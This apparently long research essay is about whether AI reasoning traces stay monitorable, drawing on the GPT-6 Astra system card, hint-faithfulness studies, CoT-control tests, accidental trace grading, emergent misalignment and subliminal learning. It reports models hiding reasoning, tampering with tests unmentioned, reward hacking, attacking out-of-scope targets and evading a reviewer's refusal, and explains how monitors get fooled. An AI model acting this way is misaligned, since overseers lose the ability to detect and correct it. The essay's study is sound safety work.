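The no-trace time horizon puts a number on silent ability. It is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that a model completes half the time without writing any reasoning. Researchers give the model tasks with known or estimated human times, make it answer immediately, and fit a curve to its success rate. If a task takes a person t minutes, the curve puts the model's chance of success at

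p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where h is the horizon and s sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) that Astra has a horizon of 30.9 minutes on competition mathematics, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautioned that it had little time for testing and that Astra's training data may have included some of the problems, which would inflate the result.

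An independent estimate, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), used a much wider range of tasks, with 31 sets of short-answer questions in mathematics, puzzles, programming and other fields. The prompt required Astra to give its final answer as the first token, and its replies used no reasoning tokens. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the sets. The suite had too few tasks long enough for Astra to fail, so the fitted curve was nearly flat and gave a horizon of 150 minutes with no useful upper limit.

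To get a usable figure, the researchers added ten hypothetical sets of tasks that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. The horizon then fell to 18.7 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8 minutes to an hour. The assumption is reasonable, since Astra already fails many shorter puzzles, but the estimate depends heavily on which sets are added. Adding a single set of 32-hour tasks would give about 1.6 hours, while adding twenty sets starting at one hour would give 13 minutes. When the researchers instead left out the sets that Astra had mastered, they got 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low. Overall, they judged the horizon to be between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes.

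Astra's fitted success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, with s at about 0.55. It is 80% on tasks that take a person a minute and a half, 50% on 18.7-minute tasks and about 26% on two-hour tasks. A horizon of 18.7 minutes therefore doesn't mean that Astra reliably completes all shorter tasks.

Horizons also varied widely by subject, from 15 seconds on KenKen number puzzles to 2.6 hours on spotting sabotage from an agent's actions. This range covers the 16 sets that gave a usable horizon of their own, a few of which were outside the short-answer group. Human time is a poor measure of reasoning in tasks like spotting sabotage, where a person may spend most of the time reading. Redwood Research gives the example of finding a detail in 200,000 words, which a model can do in one pass but would probably take a person well over an hour.

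Contamination is unlikely to explain the whole jump, because Astra also does far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on freshly written questions that chain several facts together. It still fails some questions that a person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes. Understanding AI cites another test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a trace were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 solved 20% of a set of tasks (odds of 1 to 4), Astra would solve about 68%.

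In a quick follow-up to the independent estimate, adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to each prompt raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points, from 77%. Wei and colleagues had found that rows of dots gave the models of 2022 almost no benefit. The added numbers contain no reasoning, so Astra must be using the extra positions for computation that doesn't appear in the text, which complicates the idea of "no trace". A future model might be able to use the words of an ordinary, harmless trace in the same way.

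Before Astra, the trend suggested that models would depend more and more on written reasoning for their hardest work. Kwa and colleagues had estimated that horizons for software tasks done with a trace doubled every 182 days, and Redwood Research found that no-trace horizons were doubling about half as fast. At those rates, horizons would grow about 16-fold in two years with a trace and about 4-fold without one. The researchers who later tested Astra had used data up to April 2026 to predict that no-trace horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. If UK AISI's figure is right, Astra reached 30 minutes about three years early, at least in mathematics.

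### What caused Astra's decline in monitorability

Astra's traces were also harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI attributes this mostly to the traces being shorter and less informative, and found that monitorability largely recovered when Astra wrote longer ones. This is expected if Astra had less need to write out its reasoning. Looped layers and better pretraining would both reduce that need, so the finding doesn't show which was responsible.

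Pachocki told critics that the causes of declining monitorability didn't depend on changes in architecture. His essay names stronger pretraining as one cause and models' improved ability to reason about and manipulate their own reasoning as another. The third is that models now reason in the middle of conversations with people, other AIs and software tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges, which blurs the boundary it tries to keep around the unsupervised reasoning trace. For instance, training an agent to sound appropriate in messages to a colleague might also make it sound that way in the reasoning between them, even if the agent became no more intelligent.

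OpenAI's researchers have other evidence that training may explain a model's control over its trace. Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models. But they also found that, across several generations, models that are more capable without a trace have more of this control, so it is hard to tell whether training or capability explains it.

The size of the jump is the best argument that steady progress wasn't the only cause. The maths horizon rose from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes, which is about 3.1 doublings. At the doubling times that Redwood Research reports for different subjects, 246 to 387 days, this should have taken between two and a little over three years, but it happened from one OpenAI model to the next. Contamination could account for part of the rise, though leaked maths problems wouldn't explain why Astra's traces got shorter in unrelated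 tests. Recurrent depth or an unusually large improvement in pretraining could explain both.

The main argument against architecture as the explanation is Pachocki's claim that Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4. If so, the extra layers alone seem unlikely to explain such a large gain. But counting layers leaves out what looping may add, such as a second chance to look up a stored fact. Pachocki knows far more about Astra than his critics do, but his company has an interest in the answer. For now, the public evidence suggests that Astra's ability to reason silently grew unusually fast, but it doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

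A controlled experiment could give better evidence about the cause. OpenAI could train two smaller models on the same data with the same reinforcement learning, loop the layers in only one of them, and compare their no-trace horizons and trace lengths. If looping caused most of the decline, developers could stop it by agreeing to limit serial depth. If training near the trace caused it, they would need to separate reasoning from supervised messages more carefully. If better pretraining caused it, neither step would help much, and traces would probably get less informative with each generation of models.

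Even with a horizon of half an hour, an agent would have to write a lot down during a task that takes a person several days. But many of the decisions that a monitor looks for take little time. A programmer needs a few seconds to realise that a test will pass if its expected value changes from 108.00 to 107.99, which is well within what Astra can do silently. An agent could therefore write a long, readable account of how it repaired the invoice software and still decide to alter the test without writing that down.

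## What reading a reasoning trace can establish

A company learns much more from a trace that contains a plan to tamper with a test than from one that doesn't. Suppose the invoice agent tampers in 100 of every 1,000 runs, and the company's trace monitor flags 90 of those runs along with 45 of the 900 honest ones. Two thirds of the flagged runs then involve tampering. Of the 865 runs that the monitor passes, only 10 do, or about 1.2%, so a clean trace is reassuring. Now suppose the next version of the agent tampers just as often but writes about it less, and the monitor flags only 20 of the 100 tampering runs and the same 45 honest ones. Tampering then accounts for 80 of the 935 passed runs, or 8.6%. That is close to the 10% rate across all runs, so a clean trace provides almost no evidence that the agent didn't tamper.

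How much a clean trace establishes therefore depends on how often a misbehaving agent would have written something incriminating. Much of the research on traces is about estimating that rate.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

A trace can often be useful to a monitor even if it misreports the causes of an answer. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives a hypothetical example. A model is stuck on a maths problem, but its prompt contains a clue that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2. In its trace, the model claims to have dreamed that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The claim about the dream is false, so the trace is unfaithful. But a monitor that only has to decide whether the model solved the original problem could still do so easily, because the arithmetic has nothing to do with that problem.

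METR calls a trace strictly faithful if it acknowledges the clue. Under METR's relaxed standard, a trace also counts as faithful if it shows every major step of the reasoning, as the dream trace does.

A faithful trace can also be hard to monitor, for instance if the model writes in a shorthand that nobody else understands. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) therefore measured legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the trace contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. They had a language model score both, and several frontier models scored highly. The scores describe a model's default behaviour, and the researchers warn that they can't replace tests against a model that is trying to evade its monitor. Even when a model isn't trying to evade its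 monitor, a fluent justification written after the decision could score well on both measures.

Whether faithfulness matters depends on what the reader wants. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) criticises researchers who treat traces as a way to make models interpretable. It found this claim in 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems. A doctor who wants to know why a model recommended a drug needs the real reason. The company with the invoice agent needs only a sign that reliably accompanies tampering, even if the agent misstates its motives.

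### The argument from necessity

An agent may write incriminating reasoning because it can't do the task otherwise, or only because it tends to. Korbak and colleagues call these the necessity and the propensity to think out loud. Necessity would be the safer basis for monitoring, because training can remove a tendency but can't give a network of fixed depth an unlimited number of silent steps. Spelled out in full, the argument from necessity has five premises:

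1. The most serious harms require planning and avoiding detection, and so long chains of reasoning in which each step depends on earlier ones.
2. A transformer can take only a limited number of such steps before it has to write something.
3. It writes in ordinary language, which people and other models understand.
4. The reasoning it writes includes the part that would give the plan away.
5. A monitor that reads this part will recognise it.

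If all five hold, a monitor will catch any system that attempts one of these harms. Korbak and colleagues argue for the first three, with reservations, and acknowledge that the fourth doesn't follow from them.

Some researchers think many severe harms will require difficult reasoning, but they expect exceptions, especially as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes work. For example, an agent that already has permission to delete a customer database could do great damage in one step. How many reasoning steps a model can take without writing them down depends on its architecture, and recurrent depth raises the limit. Models learn to use ordinary language in pretraining, but nothing in the architecture stops them from giving words private meanings.

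The fourth premise is the weakest, because a model may need to write out some of its reasoning to do a task but not the part that reveals misbehavior. The invoice agent might have to write out its search for the rounding error, yet decide to alter the test without recording that decision. The monitor would then read a long, accurate trace that omits the misbehavior it was meant to detect.

The premise is more plausible when the deception is complicated. An agent trying to weaken a company's security through a dozen harmless-looking changes over a week would have to track which changes it had made and which remained. It would have to keep that record in its trace or in some other text, such as a file of notes. The record might still look like an ordinary to-do list, and the monitor would have to work out what the items would accomplish together.

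*Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning* defends a weaker conclusion. It accepts that hidden influences can bias a plausible trace and produce some harmful behaviour, but argues that they can't support complex scheming. On this view, monitoring forces a misaligned model to pursue its hidden aims with much less intelligence than it has when it can write freely. This seems right, and it doesn't require every incriminating thought to appear in the trace. But monitoring restricts models less as they become more capable without a trace, because a model that can silently do a task that takes a person half an hour can also silently do quite a lot of planning.

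Much of what trace monitors have caught so far probably reflects models' propensity to write their reasoning down. In 2025 OpenAI gave a monitor the traces, actions and outputs of a coding agent in training, and it was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert unit tests. A capable model hardly needs a written trace to think of skipping a test. *CoT Monitoring* suggests that it might write one anyway because language models pick likely continuations. Once a model has written that it will try to skip some tests, a hack becomes more likely than a genuine fix. Training that rewards the hack may therefore also reward the sentence that led to it.

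Korbak and colleagues couldn't tell how much of monitoring's success comes from models needing to write out their reasoning and how much from their tendency to do so even when they don't need to. They conclude that when a task doesn't require a trace, monitoring can detect some misbehaviour but provides no strong evidence of safety.

### What the hint experiments found

The best-known evidence against relying on traces comes from Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt. The six kinds of hint were a user's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, a black square beside the hinted option in a series of examples, an answer in the question's metadata, leaked grading code, and a note that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer.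 When a model switched to the hinted option, the researchers checked whether its trace mentioned using the hint. After correcting for switches that would have happened by chance, they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%.

The second figure is uncertain. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* describes a rerun on thirty models, carried out largely by an automated research system at Redwood Research. R1 followed incorrect hints far less often than Chen and colleagues had reported, and its traces seemed far more faithful. Much of the difference in faithfulness may come from the judge, the language model that decides whether a trace acknowledges the hint. The rerun came close to the published figure with Claude 3 Opus as judge, but the same traces received much higher scores with the newer Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody had labelled the traces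 by hand, so we can't say which judge was right.

In the rerun, all thirty models also acknowledged incorrect hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. One possible reason is that a model given a correct hint can sometimes solve the problem without relying on it, in which case a trace that omits the hint may be accurate. Excluding every question that a model could sometimes answer without a hint reduced the gap to 19 points. A single disclosure rate therefore combines misleading omissions with omissions that aren't misleading.

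METR's more basic objection was that Chen and colleagues' hints were too easy. If a professor says the answer is A, a model can use that without writing anything, so we have no particular reason to expect it in the trace. METR measured how well models could decipher each hint without a trace. It classed a hint as trivial if the model gave the right answer at least 99% of the time, and as requiring a trace if it did so at most 1% of the time. METR copied three of Chen and colleagues' hints, and all three were trivial for every model it tested.

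METR then wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One hid the answer in a sum that required counting the characters in a sentence, and another hid it in an email exchange about a brainteaser. The questions were maths problems with whole-number answers, and METR kept only those that the model had failed all ten times. If a model then got one right, it had almost certainly used the clue.

In 21,272 runs with clues that required a trace, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. Clue use was detectable even when traces were unfaithful. A detector given the question, the trace and the output, but not the clue, identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly ruled out clue use in 96.2% of the others. When the clues were trivial, it still identified 99% of the runs that used them.

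These results are strong evidence that a model will show the steps it needs to write down, at least for the models METR tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B. One reason for caution is that the models usually ignored the clues, so METR used an unnatural prompt to make them pay attention, which could also have made them mention the clues more. METR tried to compensate by prompting the models to hide their reasoning, and the results held up against modest efforts of this kind. Another is that deciphering the clue was both the difficult part of the task and the part METR wanted to detect, so the fourth premise of the necessity argument was true by design. This differs from the case of an agent that does difficult, legitimate work and makes one easy, illegitimate decision.

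Disclosure of simple hints also varies widely among later models. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* reports how often models followed a simple hint without disclosing it, minus how often they gave the same answer with no hint. The difference was 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and 38 for GPT-5.5. Complex hints barely increased how often the models gave the hinted answer, so there was little influence to disclose or conceal.

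### OpenAI's monitorability suite

A hint experiment tests one kind of influence. OpenAI's December 2025 suite covers many more, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments (an environment is a task and the files and tools the model can use). The suite includes normal work as well as sycophancy, bias and various kinds of misbehaviour.

The suite has three types of test. In an intervention test, the researchers change the model's environment, for example by adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change affected the answer. A process test uses problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires one of a small set of theorems. Experts list these solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In an outcome-property test, the monitor predicts something about the result that the researchers can check independently. For the invoice agent, this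 could be whether it changed the expected value.

The main score, g-mean², multiplies two rates, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains:

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

A monitor's g-mean² is its sensitivity, the share of positive cases it flags, multiplied by its specificity, the share of negative cases it passes. The company's first monitor flagged 90% of tampering runs and passed 95% of honest ones, so its g-mean² is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. When the agent writes less about its tampering, sensitivity drops to 0.20 and g-mean² falls to 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19. A monitor that never flags anything would be right about 90% of the runs, because 90% are honest, but its g-mean² would be zero.

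The score does not depend on how common misbehaviour is. If the agent tampered only once in 1,000 runs, the first monitor would still score 0.855, but it would wrongly flag about 55 honest runs for every tampering run it caught. Korbak and colleagues point out that such a monitor can still be useful when the company can easily have the agent try again.

OpenAI found that in almost every setting, monitors did much better with traces than with only actions and final outputs. Monitors did worst on Scruples, a test of sycophancy. Longer traces were easier to monitor. Giving the monitor more compute also helped, and helped more when it could read the trace.

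Reinforcement learning, which many researchers had feared would damage traces, had little effect on monitorability in the two large training runs that OpenAI examined. Monitorability rose early on and then changed little. OpenAI acknowledged that two runs are a small sample and that much larger runs might turn out differently.

To study model size, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute ranged over a factor of 100. It then compared large models with smaller ones that matched their capability by reasoning for longer. The smaller models were generally easier to monitor. A developer could therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. This would require extra computing or slightly reduce capability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model only once, and one departed noticeably from the trend, so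 the size of the tax is uncertain.

OpenAI also tried asking models about their behaviour after they had answered, for example whether they had used the hint. This improved monitorability, especially when the model had originally reasoned only briefly. The improvement was larger when the monitor could read the models' reasoning about these follow-up questions than when it saw only their replies, so the reasoning contained information that the replies left out.

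### Astra's scores

On this suite, Astra's lower monitorability comes mostly from its short traces, which are empty or nearly empty more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's. But on two tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions that include a patient's opinion, Astra is harder to monitor even when both models write long traces. On these tests, OpenAI's change to the prompt shifts Astra's answers, while the trace reads like an independent argument. This resembles the nudged reasoning that Macar and colleagues found, and a longer trace doesn't fix it.

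The models also word their workarounds differently on the coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. Astra tends to describe its workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more plainly describes bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't consider this proof of deliberate concealment, but a monitor looking for an admission will find one less often in Astra's reasoning.

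Monitors that saw only Astra's actions and outputs did better than they had with GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. When monitors saw everything, they generally did worse. OpenAI thinks highly destructive actions would usually be enough to raise an alarm on their own. Traces matter most when the actions could also have an innocent explanation. For example, if a model does badly on a research task, the result alone won't show whether it tried and failed or held back.

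Less informative traces also make other safety results harder to interpret. OpenAI reran 54,218 internal coding tasks with both models and, judging from their traces, found 34 serious instances of misaligned behaviour for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the improvement might therefore be due to Astra's traces disclosing less. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because Astra also did better in tests that score behaviour directly. For example, after an automated reviewer refused permission for an action, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none.

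### Whether a model can control its trace

Monitoring a model's reasoning trace relies on the model not shaping the trace to mislead. OpenAI introduced a test suite called CoT-Control in March 2026 to measure whether models could do this. Its more than 13,000 tasks combine questions from existing benchmarks with instructions about the trace, such as using only lowercase letters, avoiding certain keywords or adding a given word to every sentence. A model's controllability is the share of its traces that comply with these instructions.

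OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports controllability scores from 0.1% to 15.4% across 13 reasoning models. The models usually understood the instruction, and many noticed in their traces that they were breaking it but continued anyway. Larger models had somewhat more control, while longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced it. One small open model, OLMo-3-7B, lost more than 90% of its controllability during reinforcement learning on maths. Telling models they were being monitored raised the scores slightly.

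Astra has much more control over its reasoning traces. When OpenAI looked only at traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking had followed the instruction in 1.7% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. OpenAI compares traces of similar length because longer ones are harder to control, so a model could seem to have gained control merely by writing less. The 60.9% therefore isn't directly comparable with the 15.4% from March, which covers traces of all lengths.

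OpenAI's examples show two different abilities. In one, Astra solved a physics problem while alternating upper and lower case throughout its trace. This took control over the trace, but a monitor could still read the calculation. In the other, OpenAI asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about something else. Astra filled its trace with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk and answered correctly. It could write anything in the trace because it didn't need one to recall a name. The second example is more worrying for monitoring, and it depends on the ability to answer without a trace as well as control over what the trace contains.

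A model's control over the style of its reasoning is also an imperfect guide to whether a monitor will fail. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared controllability with monitorability across 12 models, using six of the evaluations in OpenAI's suite. The relationship between them depended on the instruction and the evaluation. A developer therefore can't assume that a model with low controllability is easy to monitor. CoT-Control also tests whether a model follows a user's instruction, whereas the danger is a model that misleads its monitor without being told to.

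Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI had it try to, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning inside unrelated text.

### How grading can damage a trace

Developers could easily make the mistake of teaching a model to hide its reasoning. Suppose the invoice agent earns 1 point in training whenever the test passes. An honest repair works 30% of the time, so it earns 0.3 points on average, while changing the test's expected value always earns 1. A developer notices the tampering and subtracts 1 point whenever the trace mentions it. Tampering now earns 0 if the trace mentions it, less than an honest repair, but still earns 1 if the trace doesn't. If the agent can tamper without writing about it, training will push it to do so. The monitor's alarms will then stop, and the developer may think the tampering has stopped too.

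OpenAI has shown that this can happen, and its policy is not to grade traces while training reasoning models. But in 2026 a new automated system found that OpenAI had accidentally done so, because some graders, the language models that score outputs during reinforcement learning, could see the traces. OpenAI listed GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two mini models as affected. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

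Anthropic had made similar mistakes. Graders had access to traces in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research criticised Anthropic's procedures in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, but added that the company's risk report relied little on traces. In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, but OpenAI later found cases of its own.

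OpenAI let Redwood Research examine a draft of its findings. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes OpenAI's two main arguments that the damage was small. Giving graders access to traces had no measurable effect on the rewards they assigned, and monitorability scores stayed about the same during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found its score unaffected. The review concluded that this evidence removed about 80% of the added concern about deploying the models.

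The remaining concern is that training suppressed rare but important statements. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Suppose the model had mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of those, and the grader had marked it down each time. That would be 0.015 × 0.001, or 15 in a million, of all runs (the review's figure is ten times higher, apparently by mistake). The average reward would hardly change, and neither would a score based on hints and coding tasks. But with so many training runs, the model might still learn to stop mentioning the desire. The review's author put the chance that training had suppressed something of this sort at perhaps 3%.

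Such a model might still write out its plan when it needed to reason about a harmful action, so a monitor could stop the action. But the developer would lose early evidence that the model had bad goals. A company that uses traces mainly to block actions could therefore reasonably worry less about accidental grading than one that uses them to find out what goals its models have.

Keeping graders away from traces may not be enough to preserve them. The review points out that rewards for good final outputs can also change the trace, and that developers train new models partly on the outputs of older ones, which may pass on damaged traces. Either effect could matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. Korbak and colleagues describe a slower process in which developers repeatedly use a monitor to find ways of cheating and remove them from the training tasks, leaving the kinds that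 the monitor missed.

### Traces in the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR examined the agents' reasoning as well as their behaviour and concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. A list of the commands they ran might not be enough to tell these aims apart.

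Traces also helped OpenAI study how agents with separate tasks had come to work together. The company gave GPT-5.6 Sol problems very similar to those in the incident and looked for signs that the model was thinking about other agents. In 43% of the traces from a representative sample of runs, the model speculated that other agents might be present and that it might be possible to contact them. This shows that the idea comes up often in such tasks, even when an agent doesn't act on it, but it doesn't show what caused the original attack.

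Fewer than 4% of Astra's traces contained such speculation. Astra writes less down, so that figure alone could mean that it had fewer such thoughts or only that it wrote fewer of them down. A separate test of behaviour suggests a real difference. When OpenAI placed a simulated message board in the models' environment, GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with it in 84% of runs and followed its improper instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% of runs and never followed the instructions.

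UK AISI got a less reassuring result when it tested Astra on simulated cybersecurity challenges. In every trace from a subset of runs chosen because they were more likely to lead to out-of-scope behaviour, Astra considered which targets were in scope, yet it often went on to attack others. It therefore probably didn't attack them out of ignorance of the limits. In the traces, Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, but the institute couldn't tell how much this influenced its actions. If Astra attacked only because it believed the targets were fake, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it would act against real ones. Reading more traces won't settle this, because a model can mention a belief that has no effect on its actions. The institute would have to change what Astra believes about its environment and see whether the attacks stop.

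## Dispositions that persist inside reasoning models

Changing what Astra believes about its environment would stop the attacks only if Astra acts on that belief. If training has left it with a tendency to attack any system it can reach, the attacks will continue whatever the trace contains about simulations. Language models pick up many tendencies before they learn to reason at length, for example by imitating text in pretraining and through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples.

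Training a model to reason might remove a bad tendency, because working through a problem lets the model correct a bad first response. The tendency might instead persist but become visible, if the model writes down what it is about to do. Or it might persist while the trace has little to do with the model's behaviour. A laboratory can worry less about dispositions if it expects the training to remove them, and should invest in trace monitors if it expects traces to reveal them. If it expects neither, it needs methods that don't depend on the trace.

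### Harmful training that spreads

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect with bad advice as the training data. They generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, such as health and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank.

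GPT-4o doesn't reason at length before it answers, so the researchers also tested o3-mini, which does. They used reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded insecure code or wrong advice, and o3-mini became broadly misaligned too. A reward is a number and carries far less information than thousands of written examples, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the training drew on a representation of bad behaviour the model already had. A version of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained version, so the model's earlier tendencies seem to have affected the result.

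The original o3-mini often wrote in its trace that it was answering as ChatGPT. After the harmful training, some traces named a different character, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy" persona. The misaligned models made these references only occasionally, though on substantially more prompts than models rewarded for good advice did. A monitor that looked for a declared persona would catch some of these models but miss many of their individual bad answers.

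Chua and colleagues, in *Thought Crime* (2025), fine-tuned reasoning models on harmful behaviour with the trace switched off, then switched it back on for testing. The models were still broadly misaligned. Some wrote openly that they would trick the user, while others rationalised, for instance by arguing that it is safe to take five sleeping pills at once. Monitors often missed the rationalisations. Because the harmful examples contained no reasoning, the models can't have copied these excuses from them. They could already write plausible arguments, and used that ability to justify the new behaviour.

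In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of UK AISI measured how often reasoning traces mention cheating on coding tests. They used two sizes each of the open-weight models Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS to try to reproduce an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to cheat in training became misaligned in other settings. In one version, the prompt described three ways to cheat and asked the model not to use them, but all four models still learned to cheat in most runs.

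In one set of runs, mentions of cheating rose and fell with the cheating itself for Olmo-7B and both GPT-OSS models, but Olmo-32B cheated without mentioning it. The researchers counted mentions with a keyword search, which can miss indirect wording. They also used automated monitors to compare two Olmo-32B runs. The trace left out the cheating more often when training included a strong KL penalty, which discourages a model from departing from an earlier version's word choices. In these runs, the model often wrote out an attempt at the problem and then submitted a cheat.

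A KL penalty can plausibly produce this mismatch without anyone grading the trace. The earlier model would have tried to solve the problem, so the new model is penalized for writing about cheating but not for writing an honest attempt. If the cheat is simple enough to produce without reasoning, the model can write the honest attempt, cheat anyway, and get the full reward without the penalty. Developers use KL penalties for ordinary reasons, such as keeping a model's text readable, so a company could train a model to leave its cheating out of the trace even if no grader ever sees the trace.

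How far misalignment spreads also varies. The most misaligned model in Golechha and colleagues' main experiments, an Olmo-7B, gave misaligned responses 12.8% of the time on average across six evaluations, but most of that came from one evaluation about framing a colleague, where the rate was 65%. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. In most cases, stopping the fine-tuning early could prevent it while keeping over 90% of the performance on the intended task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rates also depend on the questions, the judge and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. It tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight models and found that models with similar overall rates could behave badly in very different ways.

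A disposition that survives reasoning may still be easy to train away. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to completely suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. That is encouraging, but a developer has to notice the problem first, and the reasoning trace may not help them do so.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train new models on text that older ones wrote. If the older model has a bad tendency, the obvious precaution is to delete every example that shows it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found a case in which this fails, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

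1. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

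Reasoning traces can also carry a trait from teacher to student. Cloud and colleagues used traces and code as well as numbers, as *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) tested eight new kinds of training data, including reasoning about school maths problems, and the student acquired the teacher's preference for a particular animal from all of them. A trace can therefore solve a maths problem correctly and readably and still pass on an unrelated preference. People can't see the patterns responsible, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), though comparing a student's activations before and after training can reveal the trait.

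*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes a mechanism. Telling the teacher to love cats shifts its activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. Training the student to write those numbers pushes its activations in the same direction, making it more likely to say "cat" when asked about animals. The same numbers would correspond to a different shift in another model, which explains why the trait usually passes only between copies of one model. The paper doesn't claim to explain every case, since the effects it measures are too small in some settings.

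Nief and colleagues think the phenomenon is fragile. The experiments with open models mostly use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights W₀ and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here B is a matrix with r columns, A is a matrix with r rows, r is called the rank, and α sets the size of the correction. For a 4,000 × 4,000 weight matrix, a correction of rank 8 has 8 × (4,000 + 4,000) = 64,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 16 million in the full matrix. Nief and colleagues found that the trait transferred best at intermediate ranks and not at all when they trained every weight. With so few numbers to adjust, the student may reproduce the teacher's lists by adopting the shift that produced them, which also gives it the teacher's favourite animal.

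The effect also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. Their Qwen model named wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. After training at the best rank, it named them in 50.4% of answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, and in 12.9% with no system prompt.

This evidence suggests that training all of a new model's weights on old traces is less risky than the first reports implied. But Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4.1 models that they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works. The trait is also easy to miss because it depends on context, so an evaluation that uses a different system prompt may not detect it. Nief and colleagues tested preferences for animals, trees and bands in models that don't reason at length, so their results don't show whether a reasoning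 model would mention a harmful trait acquired this way.

### Answers settled before the trace

A trait that a model learned from training on number lists may never appear in its reasoning. The reasoning may not even determine the answer that follows it. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes on the activations at the last token before the reasoning trace and concluded that instruction-tuned models often determine their answer before they start writing.

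Predicting an answer isn't the same as showing that the model has settled on it. A probe might detect a first guess that the reasoning would normally overturn. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this more directly by cutting traces short. After each token of the trace, they made the model answer at once and recorded the probability of the answer it had originally given. Their measure, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR), is the average difference between these probabilities and the probability after the full trace:

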